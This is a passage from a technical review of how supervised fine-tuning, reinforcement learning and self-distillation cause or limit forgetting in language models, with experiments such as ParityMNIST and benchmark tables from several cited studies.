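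KL(trained ‖ base) splits in the same way, with z and 1 − z as the weights. At any fixed accuracy below 100%, the policy closest to the base is therefore the same in both directions. It keeps the base policy's ratios within the correct answers and within the wrong ones. Switching the direction of the KL therefore barely weakens the argument when the compared runs are equally accurate. When accuracy varies, part of KL(base ‖ trained) reflects how much of the new task the model has learned.

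### ParityMNIST

Training language models to convergence with reinforcement learning takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a smaller experiment that they could repeat that often. In the new task, ParityMNIST, the network sees an image from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and outputs one of ten digit labels. Any label with the same parity as the digit is correct, so for a handwritten 6, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. The old task, FashionMNIST, is to identify the type of clothing in a picture.

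The network has three layers and receives the image plus one extra input that indicates the task. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained it on 500 images from each task, with the parity labels chosen at random from the five correct ones. They then fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much worse it became at FashionMNIST. They compared five kinds of training:

- GRPO with a reward for correct parity
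- GRPO with a KL penalty of 0.1
- SFT with every even digit labelled 0 and every odd digit labelled 1
- SFT with even digits labelled 0 or 4 at random, and odd digits 1 or 5
- SFT with "oracle" labels, drawn from the always-correct distribution closest to the pretrained network's own.

Each method had about 500 results, from 15 learning rates between 0.000003 and 0.001, two learning-rate schedules, one or two passes through the data, and checkpoints saved during training.

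Training on either of the two arbitrary labellings changes the network in ways that the task does not require. If the pretrained network divides its probability evenly among the five correct labels, training it to use only one of them adds ln 5 ≈ 1.61 nats to KL(trained ‖ base). Training it to use two equally adds ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92 nats, and training on the oracle labels adds nothing.

Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy on parity while losing FashionMNIST accuracy more slowly than SFT on arbitrary labels. SFT on the oracle labels had the best trade-off of any method, which shows that SFT can forget less than reinforcement learning if the labels suit the network. This fits the three-answer example, in which policy gradient moves further than necessary. The formula that Shenfeld and colleagues give for the oracle minimises KL(base ‖ trained), which is infinite for every always-correct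 distribution. They probably mean the pretrained policy filtered to keep only correct answers, which is the limit of the closest policies as accuracy approaches 100%.

In another test, they used SFT to train a network on the outputs of one already trained with reinforcement learning. The new network matched the RL-trained one on both tasks to within noise, so the distribution a network learns seems to matter more here than the algorithm used to train it.

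Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which measure of change best predicts forgetting. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(base ‖ trained) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation between output distributions | 0.80 |
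| L2 distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activation change, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activation change, L1 | 0.52 |

Runs from different methods, including the two arbitrary labellings, fell on a single curve when plotted against KL(base ‖ trained), although the two labellings had different trade-offs between the tasks. Similarly, individual training steps that changed the KL on parity more also tended to point more in the direction that raises the FashionMNIST loss.

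The low score for Fisher-weighted distance is surprising. This measure gives more weight to changes in parameters that affect the old task's outputs, so it resembles the quadratic estimate ½ · D² · κ. It also uses inputs from the old task, which the KL measures don't. The score may be low because many of the runs moved too far for a local estimate to work, as Watts and colleagues found at high learning rates in language models.

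The table is weaker evidence for the choice of KL direction. The difference between 0.96 and 0.93 is small compared with the gap between either KL measure and the weight measures, and the result comes from one network and one pair of tasks. In language models, the corresponding fit for KL(base ‖ trained) was looser, with an R² of 0.71.

The design may also favour measures of output change. Both tasks use the same ten output units, so digit label 0 and the first type of clothing share a unit. Training every even digit towards label 0 can also raise that unit's output on clothing pictures, so a change in outputs on the new task causes forgetting almost directly. A language model also shares its output vocabulary across tasks, but its answers are long sequences, and a preference for one wording of a mathematical proof need not affect its knowledge of capital cities.

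### From new prompts to old ones

The projection argument covers only the prompts used in training, but forgetting happens on other prompts. The lemma doesn't explain why a small change on the training prompts should mean a small change on the others. Shenfeld and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, but mention interference and limited capacity as possibilities.

*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a more direct bound on forgetting, but it needs old data. It bounds the loss on an earlier task by the KL divergence between the old and current policies on that task's own prompts. Staying close to the old policy on the new prompts is enough only if those prompts are similar enough to the old ones. Staying close on alignment prompts is therefore a much weaker guarantee for pretrained knowledge, which covers far more subjects than any alignment dataset.

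In their strategy model, Cheng and colleagues give each prompt a fixed list of features and show that training on one prompt changes the choice of strategy on another in proportion to how much the two prompts' features overlap. In the limit of a weak KL penalty, reinforcement learning preserves the strategies with the most support across the training prompts, in the same ratios as the base policy. SFT preserves only the strategies that the demonstrations used most.

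The three-answer example illustrates this if A, B and C are now strategies. Strategies B and C both work on the training prompt, but the demonstrations use only C. An old prompt partly overlaps with the training prompt. On both prompts, the base policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table gives the probability of choosing the right strategy for the old prompt, depending on which strategy is right.

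| Strategy that the old prompt needs | Base policy | After reinforcement learning | After SFT on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning reaches the closest possible policy on the training prompt, but it completely forgets how to answer the old prompt if that prompt needs strategy A. SFT does better if the teacher's strategy is the one the old prompt needs. Preserving more of the base policy's strategies is probably safer on average across many old prompts, but the size of the KL change on the new task doesn't determine whether the model forgets how to answer any particular old prompt.

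The model's features are fixed, so it cannot represent forgetting through representation drift. The theorems also assume that the training prompts do not overlap with each other. If the old prompt does not overlap with any training prompt, neither method changes the choice of strategy on that prompt.

### Old and new behaviour as bell curves

Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning retains old behaviour better than SFT in language models. This is puzzling because the two objectives are usually expected to have the opposite effect. The SFT objective, KL(target ‖ trained), heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something in the target. The objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, KL(trained ‖ target), allows a model to concentrate on one part of the target and ignore the rest.

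They represented answers as points on a line. The desired final policy is a mixture of two bell curves, with 75% of the probability in an old curve centred at −3 and 25% in a new one centred at 3.5. They measured retention as the area that the trained policy shares with the old part of the mixture, divided by 0.75 so that complete coverage scores 1. They measured coverage of the new part in the same way and compared the two objectives once it had risen by 0.9.

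In the first simulation, the policy is a single bell curve that starts almost on top of the old curve. It can't be centered on both the old and new curves, so both objectives cause heavy forgetting. Coverage of the old curve fell by 0.64 with the SFT objective and 0.70 with the reinforcement-learning objective. SFT retained slightly more because the policy widened as it moved and still covered some of the old curve. This advantage is temporary, since SFT on the new data alone would eventually move the whole policy to the new position.

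In the second simulation, the policy has two curves. The first roughly covers the old behaviour, but it starts at −3.5 instead of −3, so initial coverage is only about 0.80. The second starts at 0.5, some way from the new target. Here SFT forgot more than reinforcement learning, the reverse of the first simulation. Coverage of the old behaviour fell by 0.12 with the SFT objective, roughly 15% of its initial value, and hardly at all with the reinforcement-learning objective. SFT stretched the second curve towards the new data and then moved probability from the first curve to cover it. Reinforcement learning shifted the second curve towards the new data and largely left the first alone.

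A language model has many kinds of behaviour before alignment begins, so the second simulation is the better analogy. But the result depends on the settings. The SFT run used a learning rate of 0.15 and the reinforcement-learning run 0.01, because SFT at 0.01 did not learn the new target. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when Chen and colleagues increased the distance between the policy's second curve and the new target from 3 to 4–6. This suggests that on-policy training protects old behaviour best when the model can already do something close to the new task.

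### What the training target includes

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved theorems about the two-curve simulation. When the curves are far apart, the old curve moves negligibly, but its weight in the mixture can still fall to zero, so that the policy stops using it.

SFT on new data alone drives w, the weight that the policy gives to the old curve, to zero, however far apart the curves are. If the curves don't overlap and the new one is already correct, the SFT loss exceeds its minimum by ln[1/(1 − w)], which is 1.39 nats at w = 0.75, 0.69 at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 0. Every reduction in w lowers the loss, so training continues until the old behaviour is gone, even though the model represents it perfectly. With rehearsal, where a fraction of the SFT data comes from the old distribution, the best w equals that fraction, so 10% old data leads to a weight of 10%.

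For reinforcement learning, they prove that the best policy gives the old curve exactly the weight it has in the target. But their target is the full mixture, which already contains the old behaviour, whereas the SFT target contains only new data. The comparison therefore changes both the direction of the KL divergence and the target.

Changing the target and the direction of the divergence separately shows that, in this model, what the policy retains at the end of training depends on the target, while the direction affects only the path it takes. SFT on data from the full mixture also retains the old behaviour in the right proportion, as the result on rehearsal shows. Minimising KL(trained ‖ target) with only the new curve in the target also leads to an old weight of zero, because the divergence cannot reach zero otherwise. It is unclear which target Chen and colleagues used for reinforcement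 learning, since their main text describes fitting the new part and their appendix describes fitting the mixture.

In practice, reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour in its target through the KL penalty, and a stronger penalty keeps more of it. In the three-answer example, the best policy with a penalty of β = 1 still gives the failing answer A a probability of 0.36. With β = 0.05, the value Chen and colleagues used in their language-model experiments, that probability falls to about three in a billion. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan find that the old behaviour can also disappear when the penalty is too weak in TTT-Discover, a recent training method that favours the highest-scoring answers. The theorem on reinforcement learning therefore poorly explains low forgetting in runs with little or no penalty.

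Sampling causes a further problem even when the target is right. If the old behaviour has a weight of 1%, a batch of 64 sampled answers has a 53% chance of containing no example of it, and the update is then the same as if only the new behaviour existed. Replacing 5% of the samples with old data lowers that chance to about 2%. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that reweighting the samples keeps the average update the same, so rehearsing a little old data can make reinforcement learning more reliable without changing its goal.

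## Language-model experiments comparing supervised fine-tuning with on-policy training

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their argument on Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, an already aligned model. They trained it separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and tool use, where the model reads a description of some software functions and has to call the right one. To measure forgetting, they averaged six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks:

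- HellaSwag, commonsense sentence completion
- WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to
- MMLU, multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects
- TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions
- IFEval, instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit
- HumanEval, short programming problems.

SFT and GRPO used the same prompts, and GRPO had no KL penalty. The SFT data contained one correct answer per prompt from a stronger model, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. R1 writes long chains of reasoning that a small instruct model would rarely produce, so the mathematics data were probably very far from the base policy.

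### Comparing the best runs of each method

Any method forgets less if it trains gently and learns little, so comparing one run of each method is not very informative. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and plotted each one's accuracy on the new task against its average on the old benchmarks. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both. For example, suppose three models have new-task and old-task scores of 60 and 62, 65 and 58, and 62 and 57. The third is off the frontier because the second beats it on both. The researchers kept every model within two points of the frontier and fitted smooth curves through them, so the curves show what a well-tuned run can achieve rather than a typical result.

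The listed settings allow 80 combinations for SFT and only 10 for GRPO, which gives SFT more chances of a lucky result. Even so, GRPO did better on all three tasks. Its scores on the old benchmarks stayed almost level as accuracy on the new task rose. With SFT on mathematics, even small gains came with sharp losses on the old benchmarks. On chemistry and tool use, models trained with SFT kept some of their old skills at first but lost them quickly as they approached high accuracy. SFT on chemistry also caused substantial forgetting in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters. However, the lowest SFT learning rate was 0.00001, and some researchers claim that better-tuned SFT closes the gap.

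Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the looser fit between forgetting and KL(base ‖ trained) in these experiments (an R² of 0.71) to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the errors of the fit average zero. But the errors of any least-squares fit with a constant term average zero, so this isn't evidence of noise. Noise probably explains part of the difference from ParityMNIST, because the KL between distributions over long answers has to be estimated from samples. Other causes of forgetting could still account for much of the variation that the fit doesn't explain.

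### More models and more sources of answers

Chen and colleagues tested fewer settings but more models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion. The new tasks were IFEval-style instruction following, MMLU, and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Each task had 10,000 to 13,000 training prompts, and most runs went through them twice.

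The three main methods differed in the source of their training answers. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Self-SFT used correct answers that the model itself had produced before training, in five attempts per prompt. GRPO sampled five new answers per prompt during training and applied a KL penalty. The experiments measured forgetting on the two tasks not used for training, on a set of mathematics problems and on the two safety datasets.

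The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points, for the two larger models. A negative drop is an improvement. REINFORCE is an older, simpler form of on-policy reinforcement learning.

| Model and method | Instructions: gain / drop | MMLU: gain / drop | Countdown: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, SFT | 25.2 / 27.8 | 11.1 / 38.5 | 25.5 / 36.4 |
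| Llama 8B, GRPO | 18.4 / 3.4 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Llama 8B, REINFORCE | 17.8 / 7.7 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Qwen 7B, SFT | 24.2 / 5.6 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 10.4 / 29.2 |
| Qwen 7B, GRPO | 17.0 / 0.2 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |
| Qwen 7B, REINFORCE | 5.7 / 2.9 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 11.9 / −0.1 |

On Countdown, GRPO learned more than SFT and forgot almost nothing, so it comes out ahead however one weighs learning against forgetting. On instruction following, SFT learned more, which may partly explain why it also forgot more.

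Some of these losses are too large to be losses of knowledge. Chen and colleagues also compared the models' conversational answers with GPT-4's. Before training, the larger Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons. It won none after SFT on ten thousand Countdown arithmetic puzzles, but 42.0% after GRPO. The SFT is unlikely to have erased everything the model knew about other subjects. The model probably started answering ordinary requests as if they were puzzles, which would be access loss.

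### How fresh the answers must be

Self-SFT also caused heavy forgetting. This is surprising because it trains on samples from the filtered distribution, and in ParityMNIST, SFT on such labels did better than reinforcement learning. In language models, it retained much less, as the table shows for the two smaller models. Each cell gives KL(base ‖ trained) on the new task, followed by the average drop elsewhere in percentage points.

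| Model and new task | Self-SFT | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

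The KL values suggest an explanation. Self-SFT moved the models many times further than GRPO did, so it can't have ended near the filtered policy. A training set can represent the whole filtered distribution when there are only ten possible labels, but when the answers are long, up to five samples are a tiny part of it, and training on them more than once teaches the model their exact wording. Chen and colleagues also found that cutting the learning rate to a tenth made Self-SFT forget less but learn less, even after ten passes.

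Iterative-SFT, which samples new answers at the start of each pass, did much better than Self-SFT. With Iterative-SFT, the two Qwen models roughly matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SFT on instruction following and MMLU, with little or no forgetting. Both methods sample from the model before fine-tuning in the first pass, so the difference presumably comes from the later passes, in which Self-SFT repeats old answers.

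SFT on answers generated during a GRPO run also worked well, with slightly smaller gains and slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself. These answers are off-policy for the model that learns from them, so strictly on-policy data isn't necessary as long as the answers come from a series of models that each differ only a little from the last. This matters in practice because generating answers once per pass is much more efficient than generating them at every step.

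The table also shows that KL is an imperfect predictor of forgetting. GRPO always had the smallest KL and the smallest drop, but in four of the six comparisons between SFT and Self-SFT, the method with the larger KL forgot less. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Pooling the tasks probably understates the relationship, because every method has a far higher KL on Countdown than on the other tasks, but it doesn't explain the reversals within a task.

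### The dispute over the cause

GRPO differs from SFT in several ways besides sampling its own answers. The KL penalty is the easiest of these to rule out as an explanation, because GRPO had a similar balance of gains and drops with or without it in most of Chen and colleagues' experiments. The exception was Llama trained on instruction following, the task closest to ordinary alignment.

In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than SFT, but they attribute the difference to the way rewards weight the updates, which they regard as an implicit form of regularisation. *Denser ≠ Better* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with that paper, summarises the finding as evidence that neither the KL penalty nor written-out reasoning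 is the main reason for the reduced forgetting.

Reward weighting could limit how much training changes the model. If two of five sampled answers are correct, the average reward is 0.4, so GRPO gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.6 and each wrong one −0.4, before any scaling. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect. SFT, by contrast, keeps training on a prompt even when the model already answers it correctly every time.

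Shenfeld and colleagues take the rival claim to be about negative examples, meaning wrong answers that training pushes down. They compared four methods on the chemistry task:

| | With negative examples | Without negative examples |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | GRPO | 1–0 REINFORCE, which trains only on the model's correct answers |
| Off-policy | SimPO, with wrong answers from another model | SFT |

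SimPO resembles DPO but has no reference model. Its loss here was −log σ(log p(w) − log p(l) − 1), where w is a correct answer from the SFT data and l is a wrong one. SimPO behaved much like SFT, and 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, in both forgetting and distance from the base policy. Shenfeld and colleagues conclude that forgetting depends on whether the training data is on-policy, not on whether it includes negative examples.

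The evidence from the off-policy pair is good, though it comes from one task and one model. The on-policy pair is less informative than it looks. Shenfeld and colleagues note that subtracting the average reward leaves the expected direction of the update unchanged, so GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE should behave alike on average. On a prompt the model always gets right, GRPO makes no update, while 1–0 REINFORCE makes random updates that average to zero. 1–0 REINFORCE doesn't use negative examples, but it still gets most of their effect, because probabilities must sum to 1 and raising the probability of right answers therefore lowers the probability of wrong ones.

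This also makes the two accounts hard to separate, because the effect of reward weighting depends on on-policy sampling. The updates on an already solved prompt cancel only because the answers come from the model's own distribution. With a fixed set of outside answers, the updates would all push the model in the same direction.

Chen and colleagues tested the advantage estimate by replacing GRPO with REINFORCE, which does not use one. They conclude that the estimate affects how much a model learns but has little effect on how much it forgets. The MMLU and Countdown results support this, since REINFORCE caused no forgetting on either. The instruction-following results support it less well, since models lost 7.7 and 2.9 points with REINFORCE, compared with 3.4 and 0.2 with GRPO. With REINFORCE, the Qwen model lost about half a point on other tasks for each point it gained, compared with a quarter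 of a point with SFT. On-policy data is still the best-supported explanation for most of the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning, but the advantage estimate may also reduce forgetting on some tasks.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

Many datasets contain demonstrations but no reward. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, try to get the benefits of on-policy training from them anyway. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), relies on a model's ability to imitate an example in its prompt without any training. For each prompt x with a demonstration c, it works as follows:

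1. The student, which is the model in training, sees only x and writes an answer y.
2. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, sees x and c, along with an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. The student and the teacher each give a probability to every possible next token at each position in y.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
5. The teacher's weights move between 1% and 5% of the way towards the student's.

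The loss is

KL(s(· | x) ‖ t(· | x, c)) = the average of ln [s(y | x) / t(y | x, c)] over answers y from the student,

where s is the student's distribution and t the teacher's. This resembles reinforcement learning with a reward for each token. If seeing the demonstration raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the token's reward is ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.25, the reward is −0.69. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the opposite direction, KL(teacher ‖ student), worked better in practice, so the analogy with reinforcement learning is looser for the version they recommend.

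SDFT can teach things that ordinary reinforcement learning can't. Rewards apply only to answers the student writes, but the teacher gives a probability to every token, including ones the student would almost never choose. In one test, Shenfeld and colleagues used facts about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of the questions correctly. It answered 89% correctly after SDFT and 80% after SFT.

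The method should protect old skills if the teacher is accurate and close to the base policy. On tool use, a Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct model solved 42% of problems without a demonstration and 100% with one, which is unsurprising because the demonstration contains the right call. The KL divergence from the teacher to the base model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained by SFT on the same demonstrations.

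The table below shows results for the same model on three tasks. Each cell gives accuracy on the new task, followed by the average on the six old benchmarks that the *RL's Razor* experiments also used. "Re-invocation" is a repair step after SFT in which the model writes answers to general prompts and learns from the original model's probabilities.

| Method | Chemistry | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
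| Before training | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then re-invocation | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT on every task and lost at most one point on the old benchmarks. When one model learned the three tasks in sequence, it kept its earlier skills under SDFT but lost each one under SFT once training moved on. SFT may have caused more forgetting than necessary, because Shenfeld and colleagues chose the settings only for performance on the new task.

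After SFT on chemistry, the IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 35.3, which accounts for more than half of the average loss across the six benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, a skill that comes largely from alignment training. MMLU, which comes closest of the six to testing pretrained facts, fell by 7.1 points after chemistry, 1.5 after tool use and 1.2 after medicine. Most of the forgetting measured in these experiments is therefore probably the loss of a later and shallower skill, with a smaller loss of pretrained knowledge.

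SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also needs a model that learns well from examples in its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion. It struggled to teach step-by-step reasoning to a model that didn't already do it. This is a serious limit for alignment, because turning a pretrained model into an assistant requires changing how it writes at least as much.

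### When the teacher causes forgetting

Training a model on its own answers does not protect it from forgetting if the teacher is poor or unstable. Wang and colleagues studied self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), a close relative of SDFT in which the teacher sees a correct solution or feedback. Training on mathematics alone raised accuracy on competition problems from 32.7% to 56.4% with SDPO and to 44.7% with GRPO. Accuracy on logic puzzles fell from 81.6% to 74.5% with SDPO and to 80.8% with GRPO. Accuracy on a corrected version of MMLU barely changed with either method.

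The differences grew when one model was trained on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. By the end, SDPO's accuracy on competition mathematics had fallen back to 34.4%, and its accuracy on tool use was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before any of this training. GRPO ended above its starting level in every category. A version of SDPO whose teacher moved 5% of the way toward the student at each step collapsed to almost zero after the third task. SDFT uses update rates in the same range, so its good results on three tasks may not carry over to longer sequences of tasks.

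The teacher and student can reinforce each other's mistakes. Weight updates pass an odd phrase in the student's answers to the teacher, which then rewards it. Wang and colleagues instead updated the teacher every ten steps and froze it in between, keeping the total amount of updating about the same. The average over five benchmarks after mathematics training rose from 65.3 to 71.8, which suggests that constantly updating the teacher caused much of the damage.

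They also prove that a teacher with extra information usually moves the student further from the base policy than necessary. In the three-answer example, where B and C are both correct, a teacher that is given a demonstration of C might assign probability 0.3 to B and 0.7 to C. Its answers are always correct, but its KL from the base policy is 1.36 nats, compared with 0.92 for the filtered policy. The student samples its own answers in both cases, so on-policy sampling doesn't remove the extra 0.45 nats.

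SDPO lost the most accuracy on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data, such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its GPQA accuracy fell after training in each of the four subjects. Accuracy mostly improved on tasks that were very similar to the training data or very different from it. Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues derived the same pattern for linear models with many spare parameters, although distance between text embeddings only roughly approximates the similarity in their theory.

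### Distillation into pretrained models

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) compared teachers more systematically in *OPDArena*, starting from five pretrained Qwen models without instruction tuning. They trained each model for one pass through a set of mathematics problems and measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks, including two tests of factual recall, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. All distillation was on-policy, so the student always wrote the answers and only the teacher varied.

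The experiments measured changes in the models' predictions with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergence from each of two distributions to their midpoint, so the order of the two doesn't matter. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B are below, with changes in prediction in hundredths of a nat and changes in accuracy in percentage points.

| Training | Prediction change, mathematics | Prediction change, other tasks | Accuracy, mathematics | Accuracy, other tasks |
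|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.70 | 2.63 | +9.8 | −4.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 4.06 | 0.34 | +6.5 | +0.2 |
| Distillation from the SFT model | 7.08 | 1.94 | +2.2 | −2.7 |
| Distillation from the reinforcement-learning model | 4.22 | 0.47 | +6.2 | −0.2 |
| Distillation from the pretrained Qwen 3 8B | 0.61 | 1.00 | −1.9 | −2.7 |
| Self-distillation with reference solutions | 2.31 | 0.19 | −0.6 | −0.5 |

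Distillation from the pretrained Qwen 3 8B is the clearest counterexample to the idea that change on the new task determines forgetting. It changed predictions on mathematics less than a sixth as much as reinforcement learning did, yet it lowered scores on other tasks by 2.7 points, even though the teacher was more accurate than the student on both mathematics and the other benchmarks. Xu and colleagues suggest that the student acquired the general tendencies of a differently pretrained model, which affected every subject.

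In a further test, researchers took only the changes that SFT had made to a larger teacher's probabilities, applied them to the student's own pretrained probabilities, and used the result as a new teacher. For Qwen 3 4B, this reduced the drop in performance on other tasks from 1.9 points to 0.9. Copying the larger model's general behavior therefore seems to have caused about half of the original drop, and learning the changes from SFT seems to have caused the other half.

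Across all the methods, changes in predictions on the other tasks tracked forgetting more consistently than changes in predictions on mathematics. This is partly expected because Xu and colleagues measured those changes on the same benchmarks they used to score forgetting. Measuring them also requires old data, and the main attraction of the KL law was that a developer could predict forgetting without any.

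Self-distillation with reference solutions, the method in the table most similar to SDFT, preserved old skills but improved the models' mathematics very little. Its teacher was a frozen pretrained model, which may not have been good at using a solution in its prompt. The results are consistent with the earlier finding that SDFT depends on this ability.

### Equal drift, different retention

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (Nie, 2026) argues that what matters is which states the model trains on, where a state is the prompt plus everything written so far. SFT uses states from answers the model didn't write, which it may never reach on its own, whereas on-policy methods use states the model does reach, even if a teacher provides the correction at each one.

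One experiment trained a pretrained 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on school mathematics. It measured retention as the score after training divided by the score before, averaged over TruthfulQA and part of MMLU. It measured drift by comparing the words in the partial answers each model wrote before and after training.

| Training | Mathematics score | Drift | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.448 | – | – |
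| Mild SFT | 0.512 | 0.0096 | 1.00 |
| Harsh SFT | 0.420 | 0.0109 | 0.83 |
| On-policy distillation from the harsh SFT model | 0.466 | 0.0109 | 0.95 |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 0.472 | 0.0110 | 0.99 |

Harsh SFT and distillation from the resulting model produced almost the same drift, but retention was 0.83 after SFT and 0.95 after distillation. The distilled student also beat its SFT teacher on all three tests. Nie concludes that a single measure of drift can't explain forgetting, and that the source of the training states also matters.

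The conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence is weak. The drift measure counts words, so it would miss a change in meaning that didn't change the vocabulary. Both of the student's retention scores lie between the teacher's and the original model's, so the student may have only partly copied a bad teacher. The TruthfulQA scores are all multiples of 0.005, which would fit a test of 200 questions. If so, the student answered six more questions correctly than its teacher. The student's lead on MMLU, 0.430 to 0.364, is more convincing.

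The mild SFT run learned more mathematics than reinforcement learning did, with no measurable forgetting. Off-policy data evidently doesn't have to cause forgetting, at least in a small model with mild training settings.

### From checkable tasks to preferences and refusals

These experiments are better evidence about adding a skill to an aligned model than about alignment itself. The main runs of *RL's Razor*, Chen and colleagues and SDFT all start from instruct models. Losses from SFT were smaller in the two studies that started from pretrained models. In Xu and colleagues' main results, losses ranged from 1.0 to 4.5 points across four models, while Chen and colleagues found losses of 5.6 to 38.5 points in their two larger models. The training data and benchmarks differ too much to attribute this gap to the starting point alone, but it would make sense if instruction following and refusals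 are easier to lose than knowledge from pretraining.

All the reinforcement learning in these experiments also used rewards that a program can check. A reward model that gives higher scores to longer or more flattering answers would keep changing the policy after the answers were right, so a KL penalty may matter more in preference training than it did on Countdown. For Llama, removing the penalty made a difference only on instruction following.

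On-policy training can only reward refusals that the model already produces sometimes, and a pretrained model may hardly ever refuse. Safety training therefore probably has to start with some off-policy SFT, and based on these results, that stage should cause the most forgetting. DPO is also usually off-policy. The most similar method tested in these experiments, SimPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT when models were trained on chemistry questions.

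## Sweeps of learning rate, batch size and data volume

Several of the comparisons between SFT and on-policy training either fix the learning rate or choose it by the score on the new task. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that this practice explains much of the forgetting blamed on SFT. They varied the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples that each weight update averages over) and found settings at which SFT learned nearly as much and forgot far less, without any on-policy data.

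### Choosing settings by retention as well as learning

Developers usually try several settings and keep the model that scores best on the new task. This ignores forgetting, which may differ greatly even among top models with almost the same score. Joshi and colleagues instead add the gain on the new task to the change in average accuracy on nine earlier skills, and pick the model with the highest sum. In their chemistry runs, one SFT model gained 36.8 points on the new task and lost an average of 8.5 on the earlier skills, for a sum of 28.3. Another gained 34.6 and lost 1.4, for a sum of 33.2, so they would pick it over the first model despite its smaller gain on the new task.

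The nine skills are programming, mathematics, instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU), TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, WinoGrande, resistance to jailbreaks and refusal of harmful prompts. Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct separately on chemistry questions, tool use and US bar-exam questions. They ran each setting with three random seeds, making two passes through the data each time. For SFT, they tried seven learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.0001 and batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, for 21 combinations. SDFT, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that can see a demonstration, had 42 combinations because they also varied how quickly the copy follows the model being trained.

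The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on the nine skills, in percentage points, for the settings that the combined rule selected.

| New task | SFT: gain / drop | SDFT: gain / drop |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 |

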